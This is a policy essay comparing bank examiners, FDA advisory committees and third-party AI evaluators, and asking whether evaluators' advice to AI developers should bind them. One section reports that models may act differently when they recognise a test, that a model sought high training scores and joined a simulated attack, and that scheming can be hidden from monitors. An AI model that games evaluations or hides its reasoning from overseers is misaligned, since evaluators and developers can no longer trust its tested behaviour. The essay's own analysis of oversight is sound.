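Silicon Valley Bank lent to technology start-ups and held their deposits. It put much of the deposited money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and California's regulator closed the bank on March 10, 2023.

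The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank together with California, published a review of its own work that April. On the day the bank failed, it had 31 open findings, 12 of them MRIAs. The oldest dated from June 2019, and 15 had been open for more than a year. According to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*, other banks under the Federal Reserve had around ten.

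Nearly half of the 31 findings concerned computer systems, data and suppliers, which did not cause the bank's failure. The most important findings were more recent.

| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| November 2, 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity, the bank's ability to pay depositors who want their money |
| May 31, 2022 | Issued three MRIAs, on the board, risk management and internal audit |
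| August 17, 2022 | Rated the bank's governance and controls deficient, and soon afterwards planned a memorandum of understanding |
| November 15, 2022 | Issued a finding on how the bank modelled interest-rate risk |
| December 1, 2022 | Warned senior Federal Reserve staff in a memo that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year |
| March 10, 2023 | Still had the memorandum of understanding in draft when the bank failed |

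The liquidity findings had been open for 16 months, and supervisors had spent almost seven months preparing an agreement that no court could have enforced. The draft had to pass through the San Francisco Reserve Bank, supervisors and lawyers in Washington, and the California regulator. Supervisors also waited to see whether upcoming examinations would produce more findings to include.

In autumn 2021, supervisors considered rating the bank's governance deficient but decided they lacked support because a previous team had rated the bank satisfactory a few months earlier. That year they also told the bank to expect a memorandum of understanding about its technology, then dropped the plan because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting.

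The Federal Reserve (2023) said supervisors "did not take sufficient steps" after identifying weaknesses and had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was. They had rated its liquidity "Strong" every year from 2017 to 2021, and they issued the finding on interest-rate modelling less than four months before the bank failed. A quicker agreement might therefore have required too little, or come too late to save the bank.

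The number of open findings can also overstate how much a bank has left to fix. Campbell (2026), in *Fed examiners were 'untimely' in closing supervisory findings*, reports that an inspector general found Federal Reserve staff took "several months" to update their records after banks had resolved problems. Some of the 31 findings may have been fixed or nearly fixed, though the draft agreement shows that supervisors were still worried about liquidity and governance.

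The Federal Reserve has since commissioned an outside review from Starling Trust Sciences. The firm's initial findings, from September 2026, were that supervisors knew or should have known about key vulnerabilities, according to the Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026). The review adds little independent evidence so far because its first stage only assessed three earlier government reviews, as Campbell (2026) explains in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*.

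A letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026) accused the reviewing firm of a significant conflict of interest because Randal Quarles had chaired another of its reports. Quarles led supervision at the Federal Reserve from 2017 to 2021, when staff felt the pressure to reduce burdens.

### What examiners may demand since 2025

Michelle Bowman, who now runs supervision at the Federal Reserve, blames the failure on a lack of focus. In *Modernizing supervision and regulation*, she argues that the failure exposed "critical flaws" in the old approach and that examiners should concentrate on material financial risks. The Federal Reserve issued principles to that effect in October 2025. According to Sweet (2025), trade groups praised the principles, but Bowman's predecessor, Michael Barr, who had led the 2023 review, criticised them.

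*Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) went further, telling Federal Reserve staff in April that an MRA based on a threat to a bank's safety must involve a "significant probability of significant harm" to the bank's finances, or significant harm that has already happened. An enforcement action for an unsafe practice must meet a higher standard of "abnormal" probability and harm. Senior officials can grant exceptions.

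The OCC and FDIC put similar limits into a binding rule in August, effective November 2, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). Their examiners may issue a matter requiring attention (MRA) for imprudent conduct if it has caused material financial harm or if they could reasonably expect it to. They may also issue one for an actual violation of banking law. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule.

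For lesser problems, examiners can make an observation, which the bank is free to ignore. Under the OCC and FDIC rule, examiners may not demand a plan, track whether the bank has acted, or turn the observation into an MRA merely because the bank has ignored it for years. An observation therefore has less force than an NTSB recommendation to the Transportation Secretary, who has to answer it.

The Federal Reserve also changed how examiners decide that a bank has fixed a problem. Examiners should normally rely on the bank's internal auditors instead of repeating their checks, and close the finding without waiting to see whether the fix lasts. If the problem returns, they can issue a new finding. This should keep resolved problems off the list of open findings, but it gives the bank's staff more influence over when a finding closes. Examiners may still do their own checks if internal audit is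 ineffective, as it was at Silicon Valley Bank.

The OCC and FDIC say their new standard could have caught Silicon Valley Bank's problems, because a large rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable throughout 2022. This argument is persuasive for the finding on interest rates but less so for the findings on the board and risk management, since an examiner would now have to connect weak oversight to a financial loss that had not yet happened. Some commenters on the rule argued that poor procedures are an early sign of financial trouble, but the agencies replied that this did not match their experience.

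Both sides can cite the 31 findings. As Bowman's argument implies, so many complaints about technology may have distracted the bank and its supervisors from the risk that destroyed it. But supervisors correctly identified the governance problem and then acted too slowly, partly because they thought they needed more evidence. The new standards officially require a high level of proof.

Examiners are already demanding less. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve began reviewing its outstanding warnings and planned to drop those that didn't fit the new principles, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Fed Moves to Drop Some Prior Demands on Banks to Fix Flaws* (2026). American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* reports a substantial fall in MRAs and MRIAs for banks of all sizes, though it is unclear how much the new policy contributed. The fall could mean that banks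 have become safer or only that examiners have stopped reporting the same problems.

### How often the FDA follows its advisers

FDA advisory committees consist mostly of outside doctors, scientists and statisticians, often with a consumer or patient representative. When the agency wants advice on a drug, it usually publishes briefing papers and holds a public meeting. The company and FDA staff present the evidence, and the members vote on questions the FDA has written. The vote is not binding. FDA regulations leave the decision to the commissioner, so a company can't sell its drug without approval even after a unanimous vote in its favor.

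Two peer-reviewed studies measured how often the FDA follows this advice. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compared votes at 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 with what the FDA then did. The agency departed from the advice 22% of the time. In three quarters of those cases it was more restrictive than the committee had recommended, and in the rest less restrictive.

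*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers meetings about human drugs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's actions agreed with 88% of the votes, but the rate depended on how the committee voted.

| Committee's vote on a new drug | What the FDA did |
|---|---|
| In favour of approval | Approved 97% |
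| Against approval | Approved 33% |

The studies seem to disagree about whether the FDA is stricter or more lenient than its advisers, perhaps because they counted different things. Zhang and colleagues included medical devices and safety measures such as new warnings, while Daval and colleagues covered only drugs. A drug that the FDA first rejects and later approves could also count as either agreement or disagreement, depending on when researchers check. For some of the drugs approved after a negative vote, the FDA may have had new evidence by the time it approved them, so the 33% doesn't necessarily mean it overruled its advisers on the same facts.

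Agreement also doesn't prove influence. FDA staff and committee members see much the same data and may reach the same view independently. On the other hand, the agency tends to consult committees about difficult drugs, so an agreement rate of 88% is more notable than it would be if most cases were easy. The FDA also decides when to consult a committee. Daval and colleagues found that it held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 but only 18 in 2021. Since 2007 the law has required the agency to consult a committee before approving a drug with a new active ingredient, or to explain why it didn't.

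### The approval of aducanumab

Aducanumab is an Alzheimer's drug that removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in patients' brains. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in March 2019 after an early analysis predicted that they would fail. With more data, Biogen concluded that a high dose had slowed patients' decline in one trial, though not in the other.

In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether it was reasonable to treat the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain, and nobody voted yes.

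The FDA approved the drug anyway on June 7, 2021. It acknowledged that the trials left uncertainty about whether patients benefited, and used a different legal route, accelerated approval. Under this route, the agency can approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a substitute measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The FDA reasoned that aducanumab clearly reduced amyloid, that this reduction was reasonably likely to help patients, and that few other treatments were available. It required Biogen to run another trial to confirm the benefit.

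The committee had not voted on that reasoning, so the FDA did not exactly reject its answer. But the change also meant that the agency based its decision on an argument its advisers had never had the chance to assess in a vote. Three members resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". (Kesselheim later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues.)

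In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, said it would pay for the drug only for patients in clinical trials. In December congressional investigators called the approval process "rife with irregularities", including unusually close cooperation between the FDA and Biogen. Biogen gave up the drug in January 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial. It said that it wanted to use the money elsewhere and that the decision was unrelated to safety or effectiveness.

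Nobody will now learn from that trial whether aducanumab helps patients. The FDA's reasoning about amyloid looks somewhat better than it did in 2021, because a similar drug, lecanemab, modestly slowed patients' decline in a large trial and won full approval in 2023. That doesn't show that aducanumab worked, or that the FDA had enough evidence to approve it.

### Who receives the advice, and who can read it

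An FDA committee advises the regulator, whereas METR and Apollo mostly advise the company they are evaluating. If the FDA agrees with a committee that a drug should stay off the market, the company must comply. If an AI evaluator recommends delaying a model, the developer decides whether to accept, even though it would lose money from the delay. The FDA's 88% measures how often a public agency agrees with its advisers, not how often companies accept unwelcome advice, so it isn't a fair target for AI developers.

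Bank examiners and FDA committees also differ in how much the public learns. Aducanumab's critics could cite a recorded vote and hours of public discussion, and Medicare had the committee's reasoning when it decided whether to pay for the drug. Depositors at Silicon Valley Bank could not see any of the examiners' 31 findings about the bank, which became public because the Federal Reserve published them after the bank failed. Banks may not disclose such findings without permission, though the OCC published its manual on MRAs for the first time in August, according to Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026).

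Regulators have a good reason for this secrecy. If they announced that a bank might struggle to repay its depositors, the depositors would rush to withdraw their money, which could make the bank fail. Secrecy also lets managers speak frankly to examiners. But it means nobody outside can tell when a regulator is too slow.

The argument about bank runs applies only weakly to AI. Customers might leave a developer after a critical report, but their leaving would not make its model more dangerous.

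### How far evaluators resemble bank examiners

Anthropic's comparison fits METR's daily work fairly well. Like resident bank examiners, METR's staff have desks at the company, talk to employees and read internal documents, so they can notice problems that an outsider would miss. But the Federal Reserve had 15 full-time staff assigned to Silicon Valley Bank in December 2022, compared with METR's six at Anthropic.

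The comparison fails because METR lacks an examiner's legal power. Federal law entitles examiners to inspect a bank whether or not its managers agree, while METR works at Anthropic by agreement. An examiner can require a bank to correct a problem, and the agency can then issue an order, impose a fine or end the bank's deposit insurance. METR cannot require Anthropic to do anything, and it has no agency behind it to act if Anthropic refuses its advice.

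Unlike bank examiners, METR can publish its conclusions, subject to narrow redactions. It told the public that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, whereas an examiner who published a similar conclusion about a bank would be breaking the rules. In that respect METR is more like an FDA advisory committee, but the FDA can act on its committee's advice.

Even an examiner's powers might not be enough to get the test repeated in the virus example. Under the old approach to banks, an examiner could have treated a weak test that used only plain questions as a problem to correct. Under an equivalent of the 2026 rules, the examiner would first have to show that the weak test could reasonably be expected to lead to serious harm, which is hard to do without running the better test. Otherwise the advice would be only an observation, which the developer could ignore.

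The bank examiner of the early 1950s might be a closer match for METR. In 1951 the OCC's instructions already described the section on matters requiring attention as one of the most important parts of an examiner's report, but Congress did not let regulators issue cease-and-desist orders until 1966. Even in the early 1950s, though, examiners had a legal right to enter banks.

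## Binding, advisory or disclosed: the options compared

Outside advice already exists at all five levels of obligation, from remarks a bank may ignore to decisions that keep a drug off the market.

| Level | Arrangement | Who decides | What is public | Who verifies the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential advice | Examiner's observation to a US bank | The bank | Nothing | Nobody, because OCC and FDIC examiners may not track it |
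| Published advice | Apollo on Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | The advice and Anthropic's reply | Anthropic before release, Apollo afterwards |
| Published advice | METR on gpt-oss | OpenAI | Partial accounts from both sides | OpenAI, though METR published its own count |
| Published advice | METR's work inside Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's conclusions, with redactions | Nobody has a known duty to |
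| Published advice | Illinois auditor's recommendations, from 2028 | The developer | A summary and a redacted report | The next auditor, but only for compliance with the law and the developer's framework |
| Duty to respond | NTSB advice to the Transportation Secretary | The Secretary | The advice, the reply and its status | The NTSB |
| Duty to respond, with escalation | Nuclear safety board's advice | The Energy Secretary, or the President for severe threats | The advice and replies, except classified parts | The department, though the board can inspect |
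| Escalation | White House accord | A committee of the company's board | Nothing, unless the company chooses | The company's internal team and the committee |
| Binding | Order to a US bank | The regulator | The order | The regulator |
| Binding | FDA decision on a drug | The FDA | The advisers' discussion and vote, if they met | The FDA |
| Binding | EU measures against a model | The European Commission | No known case has reached this stage | The Commission |

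In the binding arrangements, a public body always makes the decision. A law requiring developers to follow a private evaluator's recommendations would go further than any of these precedents.

Most proposals to give advice more force therefore involve a government or a court. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares three American ones. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would let attorneys general ask a court to stop a deployment. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block or deter the deployment of a model that outsiders find unacceptably risky. OpenAI's blueprint gives the government only an advisory role, although the company also backs the FRONTIER Act, under which a regulator could block dangerous models. (Fathom is a nonprofit that promotes licensed private verifiers, so it has a stake in this debate.)

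### Why developers might have to give up the final say

When a developer rejects a recommendation, it is judging its own product, and it would lose money by accepting. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that the companies deciding whether AI systems are safe are also racing to ship them and satisfy investors, whereas drug companies must run their trials under an FDA framework. Anthropic agrees that AI companies shouldn't be the only ones deciding whether their systems are safe.

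The Frontier Model Forum sides with industry, arguing that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety processes and governance but not replace them, because internal teams know their systems best. Those teams usually do know their systems best, but the company still has an incentive to launch. Their knowledge could also inform a binding decision, since they could explain their reasoning to whoever makes it.

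Competition makes it harder for a company to keep a voluntary promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticises Anthropic for taking back its commitment not to release potentially unsafe models and for having no gate that a model must pass before deployment. Anthropic said it worried that one developer might pause for safety while others kept training and deploying. A promise to follow evaluators' advice would have the same problem, because a company that kept it could lose customers to one that hadn't made it. A rule that covered all developers would remove that disadvantage, except against foreign ones beyond its reach.

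Developers can also deliver less than they voluntarily pledged. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give evaluators employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the company's November agreements with four evaluators but concluded that they fell short of the pledge.

The case for binding advice is strongest for releases that nobody can undo, such as OpenAI's publication of the gpt-oss weights. It is weaker for a model on the developer's own servers, which the developer can withdraw, but it still applies because withdrawing the model wouldn't reverse an epidemic it had helped to start. There is much less reason to let an outsider delay a minor update to such a model.

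Miranda Bogen, who led responsible AI strategy at Meta, now works at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that defends civil rights in technology policy. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), she thinks outside testers can't change what companies do "without a complementary suite of tools", and cites the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. She doesn't say these tools must include a duty to obey the tester, and they could equally be penalties or a regulator that takes up the tester's complaint.

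### Mistaken advice and who answers for it

An evaluator with the power to stop a release will sometimes stop a safe one. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Apollo was unsure afterwards whether its advice on Claude Opus 4 had been too cautious. Developers also make mistakes, which tend to favour launching. But a developer can correct its own overcautious decision as soon as it has better evidence, whereas it has to follow a binding recommendation until somebody lifts it.

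It is also unclear who should be liable for a mistake. If an evaluator wrongly holds back a model for two months, the developer may lose a lot of money, and patients or businesses may go without something useful. If the evaluator wrongly clears a model, people may die. Making evaluators liable for both kinds of mistake would encourage them to be careful, but it would probably also lead them to ask narrower questions. A commenter quoted in NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, part of a 2024 US government report, thought that AI audits should stay as close as possible to a yes-or-no inquiry if auditors could be liable for false assurance. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's employee survey would not fit into such an audit, because they concerned how much the evidence could prove.

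GovAI would instead protect evaluators with a "safe harbor", a contractual promise that the developer won't sue over good-faith testing within the agreed scope. That is sensible for evaluators who only give advice. But if they can also block releases, it could mean that nobody is held responsible for a bad decision.

Private evaluators also lack the public accountability of a regulator. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that members of the AI Evaluator Forum have substantial ties to the AI industry through billionaires, their foundations and staff who move between the members and the industry. He also criticises the Forum's standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, saying its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. These complaints matter even when evaluators only advise, but they would matter far more if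 evaluators could keep a product off the market.

One solution is to supervise the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need final government approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* would give the work to institutions with a record of serving the public, and suggests pairing an organisation like RAND, which has experience with classified research, with one like CDT. But it points out that no institution, public or private, has evaluated frontier models at scale. Supervision would make binding advice more legitimate, but it would not provide enough people who can give that advice.

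### How binding power could change the evaluator's behaviour

Evaluators mostly depend on developers for access, and developers may grant less of it if they expect the advice to be binding. GovAI warns that even a right to take concerns to the government could make companies less willing to take part voluntarily. If advice were binding but access stayed voluntary, companies could avoid the risk by refusing all evaluation, which would put the most open companies at a disadvantage. The obvious answer is to require access by law as well.

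Evaluators may also soften their advice if it is binding. A recommendation to improve a test takes the developer a few days to follow, but a binding recommendation to delay a launch could cost it a lot of money. The developer would then have more reason to pressure the evaluator, who might want to work with the company again. Desai describes how this could happen without outright suppression, if a company disputes a finding or pushes the evaluator to narrow its scope. Small assessors are especially vulnerable to this pressure because many could easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*.

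Future jobs create similar pressure. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who is offered a job at four times his salary by the company he is assessing, and who worries about whether he will be invited back. American law addresses part of this problem in banking, where certain senior examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. GovAI suggests similar waiting periods for AI evaluators, and rotating them between assignments. It acknowledges that both have drawbacks, because few people have the necessary skills and each new evaluator must learn the company's systems.

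Some evaluators depend less on developers than others. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". An organisation with other research and funding can risk giving unwelcome advice.

If developers choose their evaluators, they may avoid the strict ones, a problem Anthropic (2026) calls "evaluator shopping". The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) observes that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they selected, and proposes a central body to accredit and fund assessors. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, a set of policy proposals from June, suggests that government agencies rate evaluators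 on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning. Developers could then be randomly assigned to highly rated evaluators, particularly in high-stakes cases.

Random assignment is probably the best protection against leniency, because an evaluator can't win the next contract by pleasing the current client. It works only if there are enough good evaluators, and it can fail if the assigned evaluator lacks the right expertise, such as when a specialist in biological weapons has to inspect software that monitors AI agents.

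### When the model suspects a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, as Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute warned about Claude. This is a particular problem for binding advice, because evaluators with the power to block a dangerous release won't use it if the danger doesn't appear in their tests. Customers may even take fewer precautions if they assume that a model is safe because evaluators didn't block it.

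GovAI cites research on OpenAI's o3 that found that the model's explicit mentions of being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20% during one part of its training. Anthropic studied Hacker-Opus, a model that sought high scores from its training process. The company's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment, although the model strongly tended to join a simulated version of the attack on Hugging Face.

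Suspicion could also lead to the opposite mistake. A model might misbehave in an artificial scenario because it treats the scenario as a game, and the evaluator might then object to a model that would have been safe in use. Evaluators may struggle to tell which mistake they are making, because a model's stated reasoning is only partial evidence of why it acted.

Evaluators can reduce this problem by looking beyond the finished model. GovAI recommends testing versions saved throughout training, because scheming can increase and then become hidden if the model stops writing down its reasoning or learns to phrase it innocently. Evaluators could also examine samples of the model's real work inside the company. Apollo Research similarly argues that evaluators should work inside AI companies, and adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. For example, if an evaluator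 finds that a company's monitoring misses half of its agents' activity, that finding holds whether or not any agent suspected a test.

These methods require much deeper access than questioning a finished model. The companies with the most reason to fear a binding verdict would have to give the evaluators delivering it more access to their systems. A rule might therefore do more good at first by holding back releases when evaluators lacked adequate access than by acting on every alarming test result.

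### Answers and escalation

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, dated September 21, 2026, tries to make advice harder to ignore without making it binding. Jacob Charnock and seven co-authors propose continuous assessments that cover, at a minimum, how a company monitors and restricts the AI agents it uses internally and whether its models behave as intended.

Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months, with their evidence, uncertainties and any recommendations the developer had not yet addressed. The developer could redact sensitive information under narrow rules but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable. Evaluators would have the final say over the text and state whether any redaction affected their conclusions.

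The developer would then publish its own report, saying which recommendations it would adopt, how and when it would do so, and why it was declining any others. It would also publish regular progress updates. A named senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, would be accountable for the response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body.

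Naming one employee should prevent a recommendation from getting lost between teams. But GovAI recognises that this employee may have reasons to play down a difficult finding, or may lack the authority to impose an expensive fix. The board can overrule managers, but won't be willing to unless it is independent enough. As a later step, GovAI would let evaluators take particularly serious concerns to a government body if everything else failed.

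Formal escalation may be unnecessary when a problem is easy to fix. When METR found a bug that left some of Anthropic's agents unmonitored, the company fixed it in less than 24 hours, and METR's public report describes no formal escalation process. A recommendation to delay a major launch would be a much harder test of whether developers act without formal escalation.

The proposal has weaknesses as a check on releases. A quarterly report could appear weeks after a model's launch, so urgent advice would need a faster route. A developer could also publish a poor reason for refusing without penalty. Its lawyers might prefer vague answers, since a written refusal could later serve as evidence in court that the company knew about a danger. GovAI mentions that a federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach.

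The AI Evaluator Forum is more concerned with whether evaluators can speak freely. Its September letter, whose signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, sets out five minimum conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent of the developer and control their own reports.
- Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them disagree openly.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms, and speak directly to the company's board.
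- Developers should not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that survives such conclusions.
- Evaluators should get the same access as senior staff who do comparable work.

None of these conditions requires a developer to follow advice or even answer it. They would still make recommendations harder to reject, because the evaluator could explain to the board why they matter without going through management. The letter would also set a time limit on redactions, which should keep a developer from delaying a report until after a launch by reviewing it slowly.

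CDT worries more about what evaluators examine. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. According to Broadband Breakfast, CDT also warns that industry proposals focus on catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights. A developer could promptly answer every recommendation about biological weapons without anyone checking whether its model treated job applicants fairly.

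### Holds tied to agreed thresholds

A narrower binding rule would hold a release only if the model failed a condition known in advance. CDT (2025) explains that assessments against defined standards can trigger required repairs or control market access. In the virus example, the developer and evaluator might agree to stop the release if the model scored 70% on the biology test when given worked examples and repeated attempts, until the developer added safeguards. The evaluator would then apply a rule instead of asking the developer to trust its judgment.

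Someone still has to choose the threshold, and a developer that helps choose it will prefer a high one. The evaluator must also be free to run the test properly. If the agreement specified only plain questions, the model in the example would pass with 66% and the hold would never apply. A threshold also covers only dangers that somebody anticipated, so an evaluator who discovered a new one could only give advice.

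Thresholds are even harder to write for scheming. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make confidently in order to continue safely:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
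4. The developer would detect such reasoning if it occurred.

Apollo does not present these as a legal test, but a rule could make them one by blocking a release until the developer had supported all four. The third is fairly clear, because a single confirmed attempt would disprove it. For the second, a rule would have to specify how strong the tests must be, and two competent evaluators might disagree about that.

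Some of Anthropic's suggested triggers avoid this difficulty. Under one option in its framework, a government agency could act if a developer had not completed and published the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, or if the evaluator lacked enough time or access. An official can check most of these without deciding how dangerous a model is. The fourth trigger is a finding, by the developer or the evaluator, that a deployed model poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

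Anthropic suggests that policymakers could prevent abuse by forbidding the agency to act on its own assessment of risk. This would protect developers from an arbitrary or politically motivated regulator, but it would also make the choice of evaluator crucial. If the developer and a lenient evaluator both called a model safe, the agency could not overrule them merely because it disagreed. The EU took nearly the opposite approach, since the Commission must do its own evaluation before it can demand that a developer reduce a risk.

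### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, developers release 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous and would each cause one serious harm. An evaluator flags 8 of the dangerous models and 19 of the 190 safe ones. The evaluator is right about 90% of the safe models, but 19 of its 27 flags are mistaken because safe models are so much more common.

If the evaluator's advice is binding, it stops 8 harms and holds back 19 safe releases. If it is only advisory, suppose developers heed half of the correct warnings and a tenth of the mistaken ones. The advice then stops 4 harms and holds back about 2 safe releases. Making it binding stops 4 more harms at the cost of about 17 more needless holds:

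(19 − 1.9) ÷ (8 − 4) = 17.1 ÷ 4 ≈ 4.3

Binding advice is therefore better if one harm does more damage than about 4.3 needless holds. A catastrophe would easily meet that condition, since it could kill dozens of people or more, while a hold might delay a useful product for a few weeks.

Binding advice is harder to justify if dangerous models are rarer. With the same error rates but only one dangerous model in 200, a harm would have to be as bad as about 45 needless holds, and with one in 2,000, about 450. Someone who cares about safety can therefore reasonably oppose binding advice if they think catastrophic models are very rare.

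The result also depends on how the rule changes people's behaviour:

| Arrangement | Harms stopped | Safe releases held | Cost of one harm, in needless holds, above which it beats ordinary advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 4 | 1.9 | |
| Duty to respond, if it leads developers to heed three quarters of correct warnings | 6 | 1.9 | Any cost |
| Binding advice | 8 | 19 | 4.3 |
| Binding advice with appeals that lift 12 mistaken holds and 1 correct one | 7 | 7 | 1.7 |
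| Binding advice from lenient evaluators who catch only 4 dangerous models | 4 | Up to 19 | None, unless they hold fewer than 2 safe releases |

If giving evaluators binding power leads developers to pick ones who catch only 4 of the 10 dangerous models, the rule stops no more harms than non-binding advice from the better evaluator, and it probably causes more delay. For serious harms, protecting the quality of the evaluator may matter more than reducing false alarms.

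A duty to respond looks attractive here only on the assumption that developers heed more of the correct warnings when they have to give reasons. Nobody has measured that effect for AI. If it were real, it would also weaken the case for making the advice binding. Binding advice would stop only 2 more harms than the 6 stopped by a duty to respond, and it would again cause 17 needless holds, so it would be worthwhile only if one harm were worse than about 8.6 needless holds.

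The example also assumes that developers use a hold to fix the model. If a developer waits a month and then releases the same model, the hold only postpones the harm.

### What a rule would have to settle

A rule must first define which recommendations count. If developers had to answer every remark formally, they would have too much paperwork, and evaluators might stop making useful small suggestions. The rule could cover only numbered recommendations in a final report, with urgent ones marked separately. GovAI's proposal is unclear on this point. In one place, it would have developers explain why they declined "key" recommendations, and in another, why they declined any. OpenAI's public reasons on gpt-oss covered only the urgent recommendations it declined, so they might satisfy the first version but not the second.

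For urgent advice, the deadline should probably fall before the release instead of a fixed number of days after the report. The rule must also cover what happens if the evaluator hasn't finished by then. If the release has to wait, a slow evaluator can block it, but if it can go ahead, a developer can prevent the evaluator from finishing in time by withholding access. A fair compromise would give the evaluator a fixed period that starts only when the developer has provided the agreed access.

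An appeal could begin by correcting the auditor's factual errors. Brundage and colleagues would give companies structured opportunities to do this without letting them influence the auditor's conclusions. Someone else, such as a regulator or a court, would have to decide disputes about judgment, and the rule must specify whether the hold stays in force during the appeal. Keeping it in force could make a mistaken hold last for months, but lifting it would let a developer appeal just to get its model released.

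Emergencies require exceptions for both agencies and developers. Anthropic suggests that an agency facing an imminent catastrophic risk could impose temporary measures that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them. A developer may also need to release an update quickly, such as one that stops attackers from exploiting a flaw. Delaying it would leave users less safe, so the rule could let developers release changes that only add protection and have evaluators review them afterwards.

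Redaction rules should let decision-makers see more than the public does. A regulator deciding an appeal needs the details of a method for getting past a biological safeguard, but the public may not. GovAI suggests giving the government a largely unredacted report in serious cases. Illinois currently sends its attorney general the redacted version, which would be a poor basis for deciding whether a developer had good reason to refuse advice.

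The rule should also name who retests the model and which version they test. The original evaluator is usually the best choice, as with Claude Opus 4, and it should test the version that customers will use. A successful retest should eventually expire. Brundage and colleagues would have audit conclusions expire automatically when the main assumptions behind them no longer hold, for instance after a developer gives a model new tools.

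Finally, penalties have to match the offence, because failing to answer a recommendation, lying about having adopted it, and releasing a model during a hold differ greatly in seriousness. If the fine for breaking a hold were no higher than the fine for a late reply, a developer in a hurry would have little reason to respect the hold. Anthropic proposes penalties that rise with repeated violations and with a company's global revenue, which would make it harder for a large developer to treat a fine as the price of launching early.
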